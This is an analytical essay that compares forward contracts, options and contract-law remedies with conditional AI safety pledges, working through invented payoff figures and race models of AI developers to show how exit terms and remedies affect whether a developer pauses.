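# Forward Contracts and Options as Models for Binding AI Safety Commitments

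## Forwards, options and conditional safety pledges

A forward contract obliges both sides to make a future exchange on terms they fix today. An option gives one side, for a fee, the right to decide later whether to make such an exchange. In a conditional AI safety pledge, a developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) promises to add safeguards, pause training, hold back a release or allow inspections if its models become dangerous in some specified way. Developers have made such promises since 2023, mostly as company policy. Whether a developer keeps its promise when the condition is met depends a good deal on who may decline to perform and the consequences of declining, and forwards and options differ on both.

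### A wheat sale and a house purchase

A farmer who worries in spring that wheat prices will fall before harvest can sign a forward contract with a nearby grain elevator, a business that buys and stores grain. NC State Extension's *Grain Marketing*, a guide for North Carolina growers, explains that the two agree on a product, quantity, price and delivery. If they agree on $6 a bushel and wheat trades at $5 at harvest, the elevator must still pay $6, so the farmer gets a dollar a bushel more than the market price. If wheat trades at $7, the farmer still gets $6 and the elevator gains the extra dollar. Neither side may back out because the price moved against it. The Government of Alberta warns its growers that they must deliver the full contracted amount or risk penalties, and that they cannot profit from later price rises.

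In a textbook forward, neither side pays the other to enter the contract, because each takes on a risk of equal market value. The contract is worth nothing on the first day, and either party may later be in debt to the other, according to *The treatment of financial derivatives in BPM6*, a guide to the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) accounting standards by Valdivia-Velarde, a statistician at the fund.

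With an option on a house, the buyer pays the owner for the right, but not the obligation, to buy it by a deadline. The owner keeps the payment either way, though the parties may count it toward the price. The California Association of Realtors' *Option Contracts* (2018) contrasts this with an ordinary purchase agreement, under which a buyer who fails to buy will probably be in breach. Suppose the buyer pays $5,000 for the right to buy at $400,000 within a year. If the house is then worth $450,000, the buyer buys it and is $45,000 better off. If it is worth $350,000, the buyer walks away and loses $5,000, whereas a forward at the same price would have cost $50,000.

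In finance, the $400,000 is called the strike price, the $5,000 the premium and the deadline the expiry. The buyer is the option's holder, and the owner, who must sell if the holder chooses, is its writer. A right to buy is a call, and a right to sell is a put. The farmer could have bought a put on wheat at $6, using it if the market fell and ignoring it if the market rose, but would have paid a premium every year. The premium is the most a holder can lose. The writer collects it and in exchange takes on the price risk that the holder avoids. In a standard option, therefore, only the writer can end up owing, according to the IMF's *Annex 7. Selected Financial Issues*, a draft for the newer edition of its manual.

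Real contracts often mix forwards and options. A home buyer in Texas can sign a purchase contract and pay the seller a fee for an unrestricted right to terminate it within an agreed period, as the Texas Real Estate Commission's *I'm buying a house* describes. During that period, the contract is effectively an option. Grain contracts have a rougher equivalent, since a farmer whose harvest comes in short can sometimes buy the contract back from the elevator, according to NC State Extension. An exit fee, a sum that releases a party from a duty it would otherwise have to perform, therefore makes a forward more like an option, especially when the fee is small. Two pledges with the same headline promise can differ greatly in how firmly they bind, depending on their exit terms.

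### If-then commitments

A conditional safety pledge is usually called an "if-then commitment". If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, delaying deployment or development if necessary. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer on the idea for the Carnegie Endowment credits the term to another paper. Karnofsky had worked on early versions of the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI published the second that December. By the time Karnofsky wrote, Google DeepMind also had one, and sixteen companies had announced that they would set up something similar.

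Every pledge of this type needs a trigger, a promised action and somebody to judge whether the trigger has occurred. In Karnofsky's worked example, the trigger (he calls it a tripwire) is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. He pictures someone with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer promises to deploy the model only in ways that reliably keep a determined user from extracting such advice, and to store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

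Judging whether the trigger has been met is much harder than reading a wheat price. The ideal test would have novices try to build and release a weapon with the model's help, but nobody could run it. Developers rely on more practical tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. These are easier than the real task, so a poor score gives some reassurance. But scores can be too low if testers prompt the model badly, or too high if it has memorized similar problems. Some developers therefore act when tests suggest that the capability is near. Karnofsky found that the early policies left the judgment mostly to the companies, with some provision for informing the board and stated intentions to commission outside audits. He thought the scheme's long-run success would probably depend on qualified external auditors and on regulation, and he did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies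 from "racing toward large commercial opportunities".

In his account, the if-then form appeals partly because people who disagree about timing can both accept it. Someone who expects the dangerous capability soon expects safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it remote expects to pay for little beyond testing. The second person is reasoning like an option writer, since a promise that applies only in an unlikely event has a low expected cost. That cost rises as the event approaches, so a developer may sign readily while the trigger looks distant and find the duty very expensive once its models get close. A right to decline, worth almost nothing at signing, is then worth a great deal.

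Karnofsky suggested that early voluntary pledges could contain an "escape clause", a right to stop complying if someone outside the system is close to building more capable models. METR's proposed wording, which he reproduces, is stricter. The developer would need strong reason to think that others were moving ahead with comparably dangerous models, and would first have to exhaust other ways of reducing the risk. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its work was no longer safe. A pledge that applies only if rivals are behind, or have taken comparable precautions, is a competitor-contingent commitment.

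### From the contract to the pledge

Karnofsky does not use the vocabulary of derivatives, so applying it to his pledges is an analogy. The asset is the right to proceed, meaning the developer's freedom to continue training or releasing a model after the trigger. The developer starts with this right and gives it up by pausing, so it is the seller, like the farmer. The counterparty is the insurer, regulator, auditor or other body to which the developer made the commitment. The strike price is the payment or other benefit, fixed in advance, that the developer receives if it pauses. Settlement is the pause or the added safeguard itself, so it is more like delivering the wheat than paying a difference in price. Three forms of pledge follow.

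| | Forward | Developer's option | Counterparty's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses after the trigger | Nobody: both sides must perform | The developer, whether to pause | The counterparty, whether to require the pause |
| Equivalent in finance | Sale at a fixed price | Put | Call |
| Who pays a premium at the start | Nobody | The developer | The counterparty |

The if-then commitments in Karnofsky's paper involve no payment for pausing, so as options they have a strike price of zero. A farmer with the right to sell wheat for nothing would never use it. Similarly, a developer that is free to decline an unpaid pause will pause only if it has other reasons, such as fear of the harm, liability or disgrace. Those reasons may be strong, but they would exist without the pledge.

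Apromise can be conditional without being optional. An ordinary forward has a date, whereas a pledge has a trigger that may never occur, but this difference alone gives nobody a choice. Many financial contracts depend on events. The *Futures Glossary* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, gives the example of a contract that pays $100 if a hurricane makes landfall in Florida before a certain date, which neither party can decide. It also describes a commodity contract with a "knock-out" price, which cancels all remaining deliveries if the market reaches it. A pledge can depend on a measured capability in the same way and still bind as a forward does once testers find that capability.

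A clause that releases a developer from its pledge when a rival pulls ahead works like a knock-out if an outside body determines that this has happened. If the developer alone determines it, the clause is close to a put for which the developer paid no premium. The same problem arises with the pledge's trigger, because a developer that decides for itself whether its model has crossed the line has some of an option holder's freedom, however firmly the resulting duty is worded.

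Statisticians would not count any of these pledges as derivatives. Valdivia-Velarde excludes insurance, which pools the risk of events instead of trading it, and contingencies, in which some event must happen before any transaction takes place. The IMF counts an option to buy an aircraft from its manufacturer as a derivative only if the contract is standard enough for its risk to trade in a market. Whether the risk can be traded affects how easily a party can get out of a commitment. A trader who regrets a forward can usually cancel the exposure by entering the reverse contract with someone else, and can check the cost against a market price. A developer that regrets a pledge has no market in which to buy back its right to proceed, and no quoted price for a six-month pause.

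The bigger difference from finance is that the counterparty does not receive what the developer loses. When a derivative settles in cash, one side receives what the other pays. A developer that pauses gives up the gain it would have made by proceeding. Unlike a grain elevator, which ends up with wheat it can sell, a regulator that secures a pause does not end up with a model. Customers may go to a rival that signed nothing, which then receives much of the gain, or they may wait, in which case nobody does. The benefit of the pause, a lower chance of catastrophe, goes mostly to people outside the contract.

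This makes the strike price hard to finance, since the counterparty gains no asset it could use to pay it. It also explains why the escape clause is attractive. Karnofsky worried that incomplete enforcement would put responsible developers at a disadvantage, and a developer that loses customers to a less careful rival takes a loss with little or no gain in safety. The symmetry of cash settlement applies only to the money that changes hands, not to welfare. Farmers and grain elevators sign forwards willingly because both value certainty. Similarly, a pause could leave the world much better off without the contract's payments reflecting that benefit.

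### Forwards on the price of AI services

A different kind of AI forward already exists, and the shared name can cause confusion. *TokenBank* (2026) describes Nexilume Research's own system of forwards on the price of API access, the paid connection through which other companies' software uses an AI model. The buyer and seller fix a price in advance. If a reference price is later above the fixed price, the seller pays the buyer the difference on the covered amount, and if it is below, the buyer pays the seller. The contract does not deliver computing capacity, so the buyer purchases the service separately. The payments sum to zero once the platform's fees are included, so these forwards have the symmetry that a pause lacks.

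Forwards do not always steady a budget either. In one simulation with rising prices, *TokenBank*'s forwards cut the buyer's average spending by about $305, at the seller's expense, while the standard deviation of that spending rose slightly, from about $1,152 to $1,191. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, is more optimistic about a related proposal for futures on a standard unit of AI output. Futures are standardized forwards that trade on an exchange. Xing estimates, also from a simulation, that they would reduce the volatility of companies' computing costs by 62 to 78 percent during a surge in demand.

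Exchanges want to offer similar contracts on computing power. The CFTC asked for public comment on them in August, according to Reuters' *US CFTC seeks comment on compute derivatives as AI demand grows* (2026). The Information's *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that CME Group, an exchange operator, had hoped to launch futures on the rental price of Nvidia's AI chips as early as October but would not have approval by then. By the end of that month, the regulator had more than 100 responses and the exchanges were still preparing, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026). All these contracts help companies manage what they pay for AI or for the computing behind it. None obliges a developer to pause or add a safeguard, so a developer could honor them all while breaking its safety policy.

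No published work appears to compare forwards with options as models for safety pledges, so the evidence has to come from related subjects. Payoff arithmetic can show who gains under assumed values for the upside and the strike price, but it cannot supply those values. Contract law and economics cover paid exits and promises that one side would rather break, though mostly between parties who can put a price on the damage. Other industries have used contracts with triggers for long enough to leave a record. Developers' own pledges are the closest evidence, but the record is short because the first dates only from September 2023. Agreements to share the gains from AI, and arrangements with insurers, regulators and auditors, are relevant to what a counterparty could offer in return for a pause and what it could enforce.

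## Who gains and loses under each form

Suppose a developer's new model meets the trigger in its pledge. Let V be what the developer would gain by proceeding, H the harm to other people that a pause would avoid, and K the strike price. A developer that pauses receives K and gives up V, so its net gain is K − V. The counterparty pays K and avoids H, so its net gain is H − K, assuming for now that it counts the public's losses as its own. The strike price only moves money between them, so the two gains add up to H − V, and a pause is worth having when H exceeds V.

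The example below applies standard finance to invented figures, not to data from a study of real pledges. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the strike price is 5.

| Case | Probability after the trigger | V | H | H − V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Serious | 0.3 | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Severe | 0.2 | 20 | 30 | +10 |

In this example, more profitable models are also more dangerous. A pause is worthwhile in the serious and severe cases, but not in the mild one.

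### Four contracts

Under a forward, the developer must pause in every case. It gains 3 in the mild case, loses 1 in the serious case and loses 15 in the severe case, so its expected payoff is 1.5 − 0.3 − 3.0 = −1.8. The counterparty loses 4, gains 5 and gains 25 in the same three cases, so its expected payoff is −2.0 + 1.5 + 5.0 = 4.5. The combined expected payoff is 2.7. It would be higher without the pause in the mild case, which costs the developer 2 and spares the public only 1.

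If the developer holds an option, it pauses when V is below K, which happens only in the mild case. The developer's expected result is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, the counterparty's is 0.5 × (−4) = −2.0, and the total is −0.5. Because the developer pauses only when a pause isn't worth having, the two parties combined would do better with no contract.

A counterparty that holds the option requires a pause when H is above K, which happens in the serious and severe cases. The developer's expected result is −0.3 − 3.0 = −3.3 and the counterparty's is 1.5 + 5.0 = 6.5. The total of 3.2 is the highest possible because H exceeds V in exactly these cases.

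If an exit fee of 5 is added to the forward, the developer leaves in the severe case, where pausing would cost it 15. It stays in the serious case, where pausing costs only 1. The developer's result is 1.5 − 0.3 − 1.0 = 0.2, and the counterparty's, including the fee, is −2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 0.5.

| Contract | Cases with a pause | Developer | Counterparty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | All | −1.8 | +4.5 | +2.7 |
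| Developer's option | Mild | +1.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Counterparty's option | Serious, severe | −3.3 | +6.5 | +3.2 |
| Forward with exit fee of 5 | Mild, serious | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.7 |

The fee must reach 15, the difference between V and K, to keep the developer from leaving in the severe case. Any fee between 1 and 15 gives the same total of 0.7 and changes only how much the developer pays when it leaves. Even a fee equal to the strike price can be too small to prevent the severe-case exit, which matters most.

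An exit fee gives the developer a call option on the right to proceed. *Modular Liability Rules* (Avraham 2004) likewise treats a polluter that may pay damages and continue polluting as the holder of a call, which it exercises only if the right is worth more to it than the price. The developer in the example forgoes 5 and pays 5, so it buys back its right to proceed for 10. In Avraham's rule, the price equals the neighbor's harm. The equivalent for a pledge would be a fee of H − K, which is 5 in the serious case and 25 in the severe one. In the mild case the fee would be −4, so the counterparty would pay the developer 4 to call off the pause. Under these fees, the developer would proceed only when V exceeded H, and the total would be 3.2. Someone would have to estimate H, which is also a difficulty for courts that award damages.

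### The price of a signature

These results leave out any payment at signing. A developer that expects to lose 3.3 under the counterparty's option needs a premium of at least 3.3 to agree. The counterparty expects to gain 6.5, so any premium between 3.3 and 6.5 leaves both better off. If the trigger has only a one-in-ten chance at signing of ever occurring, the minimum premium falls to 0.33, or $330 million, ignoring interest.

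The developer needs a premium of 1.8 to break even on the forward. The parties could instead raise the strike price from 5 to 6.8, since the developer is certain to receive it once the trigger occurs. Raising the strike price does not work for the counterparty's option. The developer would need a strike price of 11.6 to break even, assuming the counterparty still required a pause in both the serious and severe cases. But at that price the counterparty would not require one in the serious case, where H is 10. A premium avoids this problem because the counterparty has already paid it by the time it chooses.

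No premium would make the developer's option acceptable to both sides, because the counterparty would want at least 2.0 for granting it and the developer would pay at most 1.5. Both sides would sign only one of the four contracts without a premium, the forward with an exit fee of 5. In the example, the easy exit makes that contract acceptable, which is a reason to examine closely the exit terms of any pledge that a developer gives for nothing in return.

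When K is zero, as in Karnofsky's if-then commitments, the developer loses 6.8 on average under a forward. The counterparty's option also becomes a forward, because the counterparty pays nothing for a pause and so requires one even in the mild case. This lowers the total from 3.2 to 2.7. A strike price therefore compensates the developer and also discourages the counterparty from demanding pauses over small harms.

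Ayres and Goldbart's *Optimal Delegation and Decoupling in the Design of Liability Rules* argues that a judge in a nuisance case between neighbors should look for the "more efficient chooser", the litigant better able to allocate the right, and worry less about who receives it first. In the example, the more efficient chooser is the counterparty, because it would choose a pause when H is above K, which is when a pause is worth having. The developer would choose one in the opposite cases. The paper also discusses rules with two choosers. If a pause went ahead only when both parties wanted it, no pause would ever happen in the example, since V is never below 5 when H is above 5.

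### A forward as a pair of options

The developer's results under the two options, 1.5 and −3.3, add up to its result under the forward, −1.8. The same is true of the counterparty (−2.0 + 6.5 = 4.5) and of the total (−0.5 + 3.2 = 2.7). The sums match because exactly one party wants the pause in each case, so the developer would use its option in the mild case and the counterparty would use its option in the other two. With both options in place, there would be a pause every time, on the same terms as under the forward.

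Finance has the same relation under the name of put-call parity. A wheat farmer who holds a put at $6 and has written a call at $6 will sell at $6 whether the price falls or rises. For wheat the relation always holds, because both sides compare the strike price with a single market price. A pledge involves two values, and the relation breaks when H and V fall on different sides of K:

- If V is 2 and H is 10, both parties want the pause, and adding the two options counts it twice.
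- If V is 8 and H is 3, neither party wants the pause and neither option leads to one. The forward still requires it, at a cost of 3 to the developer and 2 to the counterparty, though the two would presumably agree to cancel.

Where the relation holds, it explains why the forward falls 0.5 short of the best total. The shortfall comes from the developer's option within the forward, which lets the developer collect the strike price for a pause that nobody needed.

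### When the assumptions fail

In the example, V and H rise together. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives this some support, noting that people expect both large risks and large gains from increasingly powerful AI. But a single dangerous capability may have little commercial value. For example, a developer would earn almost nothing from advice on building biological weapons, the capability in Karnofsky's tripwire.

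Suppose the harms are reversed, so that H is 30 when V is 2, and 1 when V is 20. The developer's option now gives a total of 14.0, ahead of the forward's 11.4, because the developer pauses when it gives up the least and prevents the most harm. The forward also requires it to give up 20 to avoid a harm of 1. The counterparty's option is still best, but only narrowly, at 15.2. Who holds the choice matters much less if the developer loses little by giving up the dangerous capability.

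The counterparty's option also relies on the counterparty knowing H. With the original figures, a counterparty that saw less than half of the true harm would not require a pause in the serious case, and the total would fall to 2.0, below the forward's 2.7. Missing the severe case would be worse. If the chance of missing it is above one in four, the forward has the higher expected total. Overestimating the harm does less damage. The counterparty would demand a needless pause only if it judged the mild case's harm to be more than five times its true size, and the total would then equal the forward's. An insurer that bears only part of the harm would behave like a counterparty that underestimates it.

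Renegotiation could make the form of the contract matter less. Under the forward, a pause in the mild case loses the counterparty 4 and gains the developer 3, so both would be better off if the counterparty paid 3.5 to cancel it. Under the developer's option, the counterparty could offer 25 for a pause in the severe case, which costs the developer 20 and is worth 30 to the public. If such bargains were easy, every form would reach 3.2, and the contract would determine only who pays whom. *Optional Law in Property* argues that when bargaining is easy, firm property rights work better than rules that let one party take a right and pay for it, because they make better use of private information. Bargaining over a pause is unlikely to be easy, because the developer has a reason to overstate V, few regulators have $25 billion to offer, and the model may be running during the negotiations.

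Rivals are a more serious problem. Suppose half the harm happens anyway because competitors build similar models, and nobody recovers any of the value the developer gives up. A pause then avoids only 0.5, 5 and 15 in the three cases, less than V each time. The forward's total becomes 4.75 − 6.8 = −2.05. With these figures, it turns negative once more than about 28 percent of the harm would happen anyway. The counterparty's option also produces a net loss, because the counterparty would still require a pause in the severe case, gaining 10 while the developer lost 15.

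The assumption that all the lost value disappears is pessimistic, since rivals and their customers may capture much of it. If others recovered more than about 30 percent of V, the forward's total would be positive again, even if half the harm still happened elsewhere. The developer would be no better off and would have even more reason to resent its competitors.

How much harm would happen anyway depends on how close the rivals are and how long the pause lasts. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making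 the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. On those estimates, if one developer paused under a pledge, rivals could reproduce much of the danger within weeks or months.

### The value of waiting

A pause often only postpones the developer's gain, but the example treats V as lost for good. Economists would call the right to proceed a real option, since the developer can use it now or later. When an investment is irreversible and its outcome uncertain, waiting has value, because the firm can learn more and still invest if the news is good. V should then include only what the developer loses by proceeding later instead of now. This loss might be small for a developer with no competitors, and a forward with a modest strike price could be attractive, but a developer with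 competitors may lose the whole gain during the pause.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks, the value of waiting almost vanishes. Two players compete to deploy it first. Let P be the prize, I the cost of investing, q the probability that the system is safe, and D the damage that each player suffers if it is not. In the simplest version the winner takes everything:

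- The leader expects qP − (1 − q)D − I.
- The follower expects −(1 − q)D.

A player prefers to lead when the leader's expected result is higher than the follower's. The damage term appears in both and cancels, so the player deploys once P exceeds I/q, however large the catastrophe. But the leader's expected value is positive only when P exceeds (I + (1 − q)D)/q. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect a loss.

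Suppose, for illustration, that I is 1, q is 0.5 and D is 20. A player deploys once the prize exceeds 2, although it needs a prize of 22 to break even and the two players together need 42. If D doubles to 40, the break-even points rise to 42 and 82, but players still deploy once the prize exceeds 2. Tan concludes that a limited disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led to new rules on liability or on sharing the prize. A player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an even stronger incentive to go first, and that incentive grows with D.

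The cancellation depends on what each player compares. Tan's players compare leading with following, and don't consider the possibility that both hold back. Tan defends this by treating the rival's acceleration as a given once the race is under way. The paper contrasts this with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, a research organization, in which players choose before the race begins. In that work, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also finds conditions under which a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest.

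The size of the danger matters again when players can respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each stop irreversibly and that face the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low relative to the profits from advancing, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. The race ends at a predictable point if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, but if they find out slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

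Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models firms that can slow down, pause and resume while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low, pacing is the only one when risk is high, and either can occur in between. Pacing is harder when rivals can see a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

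The value of a pledge depends on whether a rival would respond to restraint. If Tan is right that it would not, a forward that binds one developer leaves the race unchanged, and the developer gives up V for little safety. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, a visible commitment might lead the rival to stop as well, and H would be larger than the developer's own contribution to the danger. A contract that binds both developers at once is valuable on either account because it allows joint restraint, which is not possible for Tan's players. But commitment does not help everywhere. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain market size firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them, and that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments.

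Tan's own remedy resembles a large exit fee. Before deploying, the leader would put money into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and would forfeit it by deploying without independent safety certification. Tan calculates that a private liability of twice D, or 40 with the numbers above, would align the leader's decision with both players' interests.

Under the formula, the developer pays this liability only if the system proves unsafe, but in Tan's description the developer forfeits it for any uncertified deployment. A certain forfeit is a stronger deterrent, and 20 would then be enough. Tan accepts that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin, so the rule suits survivable disasters. Even then, a developer that expected to lose everything by coming second might deploy and forfeit the money, much as the developer in the severe case pays 5 to escape a loss of 15.

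### Agreements with sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tests binding agreements in a race model. Two developers repeatedly choose safe or unsafe development until at least one reaches a large prize. Safe development costs more and moves at speed 1, while unsafe development moves at a higher speed, s. An unsafe winner loses all its benefits with probability p.

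Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when p is above 1 − 1/s, but competition favors safety only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe development is one and a half times as fast (s = 1.5), these thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent. Between the two thresholds, developers would be better off if all were safe, but they drift toward unsafe development because they copy whichever strategy earns most. Below 33 percent, unsafe development is the better outcome for everyone in the model.

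Han and colleagues then let the developers agree to be safe before the race. The agreement takes effect only if both join. If a developer joins and then cheats, its rival or an outside institution imposes a sanction that slows it down. A developer that declines to join can take risks freely. In the simulations, risk-takers who stayed out dominated at low risk, and safe developers who punished cheats dominated in the lower part of the middle range of risk. At higher risk, developers chose safety without an agreement. Sanctioning all risk-takers, even those that had promised nothing, suppressed risk-taking at low risk, where it is favored in the model.

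Developers can choose whether to join the agreement, but those who join are bound to perform, so the agreement is close to a forward with a heavy exit fee. It is also a competitor-contingent commitment, since the committed developers act unsafely when the other side refuses to join. The size of the sanction matters, as it does in the worked example. When punishing a cheat reduced the punisher's payoff about as much as the cheat's, some developers joined the agreement and broke it. An earlier study with the same race model, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), examined both rewards, which correspond roughly to a strike price, and sanctions, which correspond roughly to an exit fee.

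However, the model leaves out harm to outsiders. A disaster destroys only the risk-taker's own benefits, and nothing in the model corresponds to H. This is partly why leaving developers free not to sign looks attractive. If the public bore much of the damage, unsafe development would be the better outcome under a narrower range of conditions, and some of the developers who declined to sign would be those whose promises mattered most.

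People in an experiment with a similar game did not weigh risk as neatly as players do in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Unsafe choices were about as common when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60.

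The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, and players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and a short game is very different from decision-making by a company's board. Still, the pattern suggests that one visible breach could cause an agreement to break down even if H and V had not changed.

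Temptation can also grow during the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a pause between the United States and China in which both stop advancing their models but computing power continues to grow. A country that secretly resumed would catch up with the frozen frontier faster in the fifth year than in the first, so the agreement becomes harder to sustain even if everyone has complied. A developer's temptation to leave could likewise outgrow a fixed exit fee. If V in the severe case rose from 20 to 30 during a long pause, the fee needed to keep the developer from leaving would rise from 15 to 25.

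## What contract law and economics say about a right to exit

Whether a pledge is a forward or an option depends on the remedy for breach as well as the wording. A developer can sign a pledge worded as a forward and still be free to leave it by paying damages. When an American court finds a breach of contract, it usually orders the promisor to pay damages rather than do what it promised. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that the duty to keep a contract means "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it". Katz (2004), in *The Option Element in Contracting*, describes the promisor as holding a call option to buy its way out, with the damages as the strike price. If the court orders performance instead, the promisor loses that choice.

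The research is mostly about trade in goods such as coal and car parts, so applying it to AI pledges is inference. The legal rules are American unless stated otherwise.

### Damages or an order to perform

Courts usually award expectation damages, a sum that leaves the promisee (the party that received the promise) as well off as if the promisor had kept its promise. In the worked example, that sum is H − K, the same as the exit fee modeled on Avraham's rule, so damages would also lead to the best combined result. The only difference is that in the mild case the counterparty would itself break the contract, to avoid paying for a needless pause.

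That result requires a court that can measure H and a counterparty that bears all of it. Damages cover the promisee's own loss, and most people a dangerous model might hurt are not promisees. If the counterparty bears a tenth of the harm, its share in the severe case is $3 billion, less than the $5 billion it would have paid for the pause, so the breach leaves it better off. The court would then award little or nothing, and the developer could exit without paying much.

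An order to perform, which lawyers call specific performance, avoids the problem of valuing the harm. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996), in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment*, point out that a court needs to observe only delivery and payment to enforce such an order, but must estimate the victim's costs or valuation to set damages. Verifying that a developer has stopped training a model may be difficult, but it is much easier than estimating the harm from a catastrophe that has not happened. A developer that ignored the order would be in contempt of court.

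Courts sometimes order a party to perform a contract when they think money would be inadequate. Twitter sought such an order in 2022 when Elon Musk tried to abandon his agreement to buy it. A breach that would cause more harm than anyone could pay for seems a good candidate for this remedy. But the parties cannot guarantee the remedy by writing it into their contract. Markovits and Schwartz (2011) report in *The Myth of Efficient Breach* that courts in most American jurisdictions did not enforce such clauses.

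Even where an order to perform is available, the counterparty can choose not to seek it, or can sell the developer a release. In the severe case, the developer would pay up to $15 billion for a release, and a counterparty that bore only a tenth of the harm would gladly accept. The remedy therefore moves the choice of whether to keep the pledge from the developer to the counterparty. If the pledge is meant to protect the public, it needs a counterparty that cannot sell a release, or a second counterparty that must also agree to the release.

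### Is paying as good as performing?

Since the 1970s, many legal economists have defended damages with the theory of "efficient breach". If sellers must pay whatever their buyers lose, they will break a contract only when they gain more by breaking it than by performing. Markovits and Schwartz call this theory "vacuous" because, when bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach the efficient result under any remedy. A seller whom a court orders to perform can pay the buyer for a release.

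Their own defense of damages is that the seller in a typical commercial contract promises either to deliver the goods or to pay the buyer what it would have gained from them. A seller that pays has kept its promise, and breaches only if it does neither. Suppose a buyer values a part at $10, and the price and the seller's cost are both $6. If the cost then rises to $15, the two parties are together $5 better off if the part isn't made. Under damages, the seller pays the buyer the $4 it lost and keeps the whole $5 saving. A buyer with a right to performance could demand a share of that saving, but competing sellers would expect this and charge more from the start, so on average the buyer would gain nothing from the stronger remedy. Bargaining over a release also costs more than applying a formula, which gives buyers a reason to prefer damages.

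This argument depends on the price adjusting to the remedy. A developer that promises to pause without being paid has no price to adjust, so the people it promised to protect get nothing in return for accepting the weaker remedy.

Critics of a right to exit hold that a promise to do something is a duty to do it. The jurist Frederick Pollock wrote in 1881 that a tailor's customer wants "the coat, not an insurance against not having the coat". Markovits and Schwartz quote this objection and reject it for commercial contracts, though they accept that offering a friend $50 for a canceled dinner would be a category mistake. The objection seems to fit a safety pledge better than a commercial contract, because the people at risk never negotiated a payment and many would not accept one.

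Kraus (2007) argues in *A Critique of the Efficient Performance Hypothesis* that even when there is a moral duty to perform, the parties may want the law to enforce only damages and leave the rest of the duty to conscience. A developer might agree to this even if it would never agree to a court-ordered shutdown. This arrangement works only if exiting the commitment still counts as breaking a promise. If the contract lets the developer "pause or pay", a developer that pays has kept its promise, and critics have less reason to object.

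Another remedy, disgorgement, takes away the promisor's net gain from the breach. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court awarded the CIA the profits a former agent made from a book he published without the review his contract required. In the severe case, disgorgement would take $15 billion from the developer, just enough to remove its reason for leaving. The court would need to know V, the developer's gain from proceeding, but not H. Kraus raises this difficulty against a related proposal by the legal scholar Richard Brooks, arguing that promisees would have to prove facts about the promisor's profits that they cannot observe. The court would also collect the developer's profits only after the model was in use.

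Scott and Triantis, in *Embedded Options and the Case Against Compensation in Contract Law*, question whether the price of leaving a contract should compensate the other party. They see the right to breach and pay damages as one of many termination rights, most of which are not designed to cover the other party's loss. A termination right is a kind of insurance that sellers provide to buyers. Its price depends on its value to the buyer, its cost to the seller and the market in which they trade.

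One approach to contract remedies would base damages on the market price for goods with an active market. Where the market is thin, courts would threaten to order performance, which would give the parties a reason to write down every exit and its price. There is essentially no market for a six-month pause in training a particular model, so under this approach a developer that wanted an exit would have to negotiate one when it signed, before it knew how valuable the model would be.

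### When a policy is not a contract

Courts can apply these remedies only if there is a contract. In the common law, a promise generally binds only if the promisor receives something in exchange, called consideration, such as a payment or a return promise. A promise that leaves its maker free to do nothing is "illusory" and does not count as consideration. Katz describes a seller who agreed to supply a customer with as much coal as the customer wanted over six months at a fixed price. In 1920 an Iowa court refused to enforce the agreement because the customer had paid nothing for the right and could have ordered no coal. A few years later, a federal court refused to enforce a license to make Orange Crush because the bottler could cancel it at any time.

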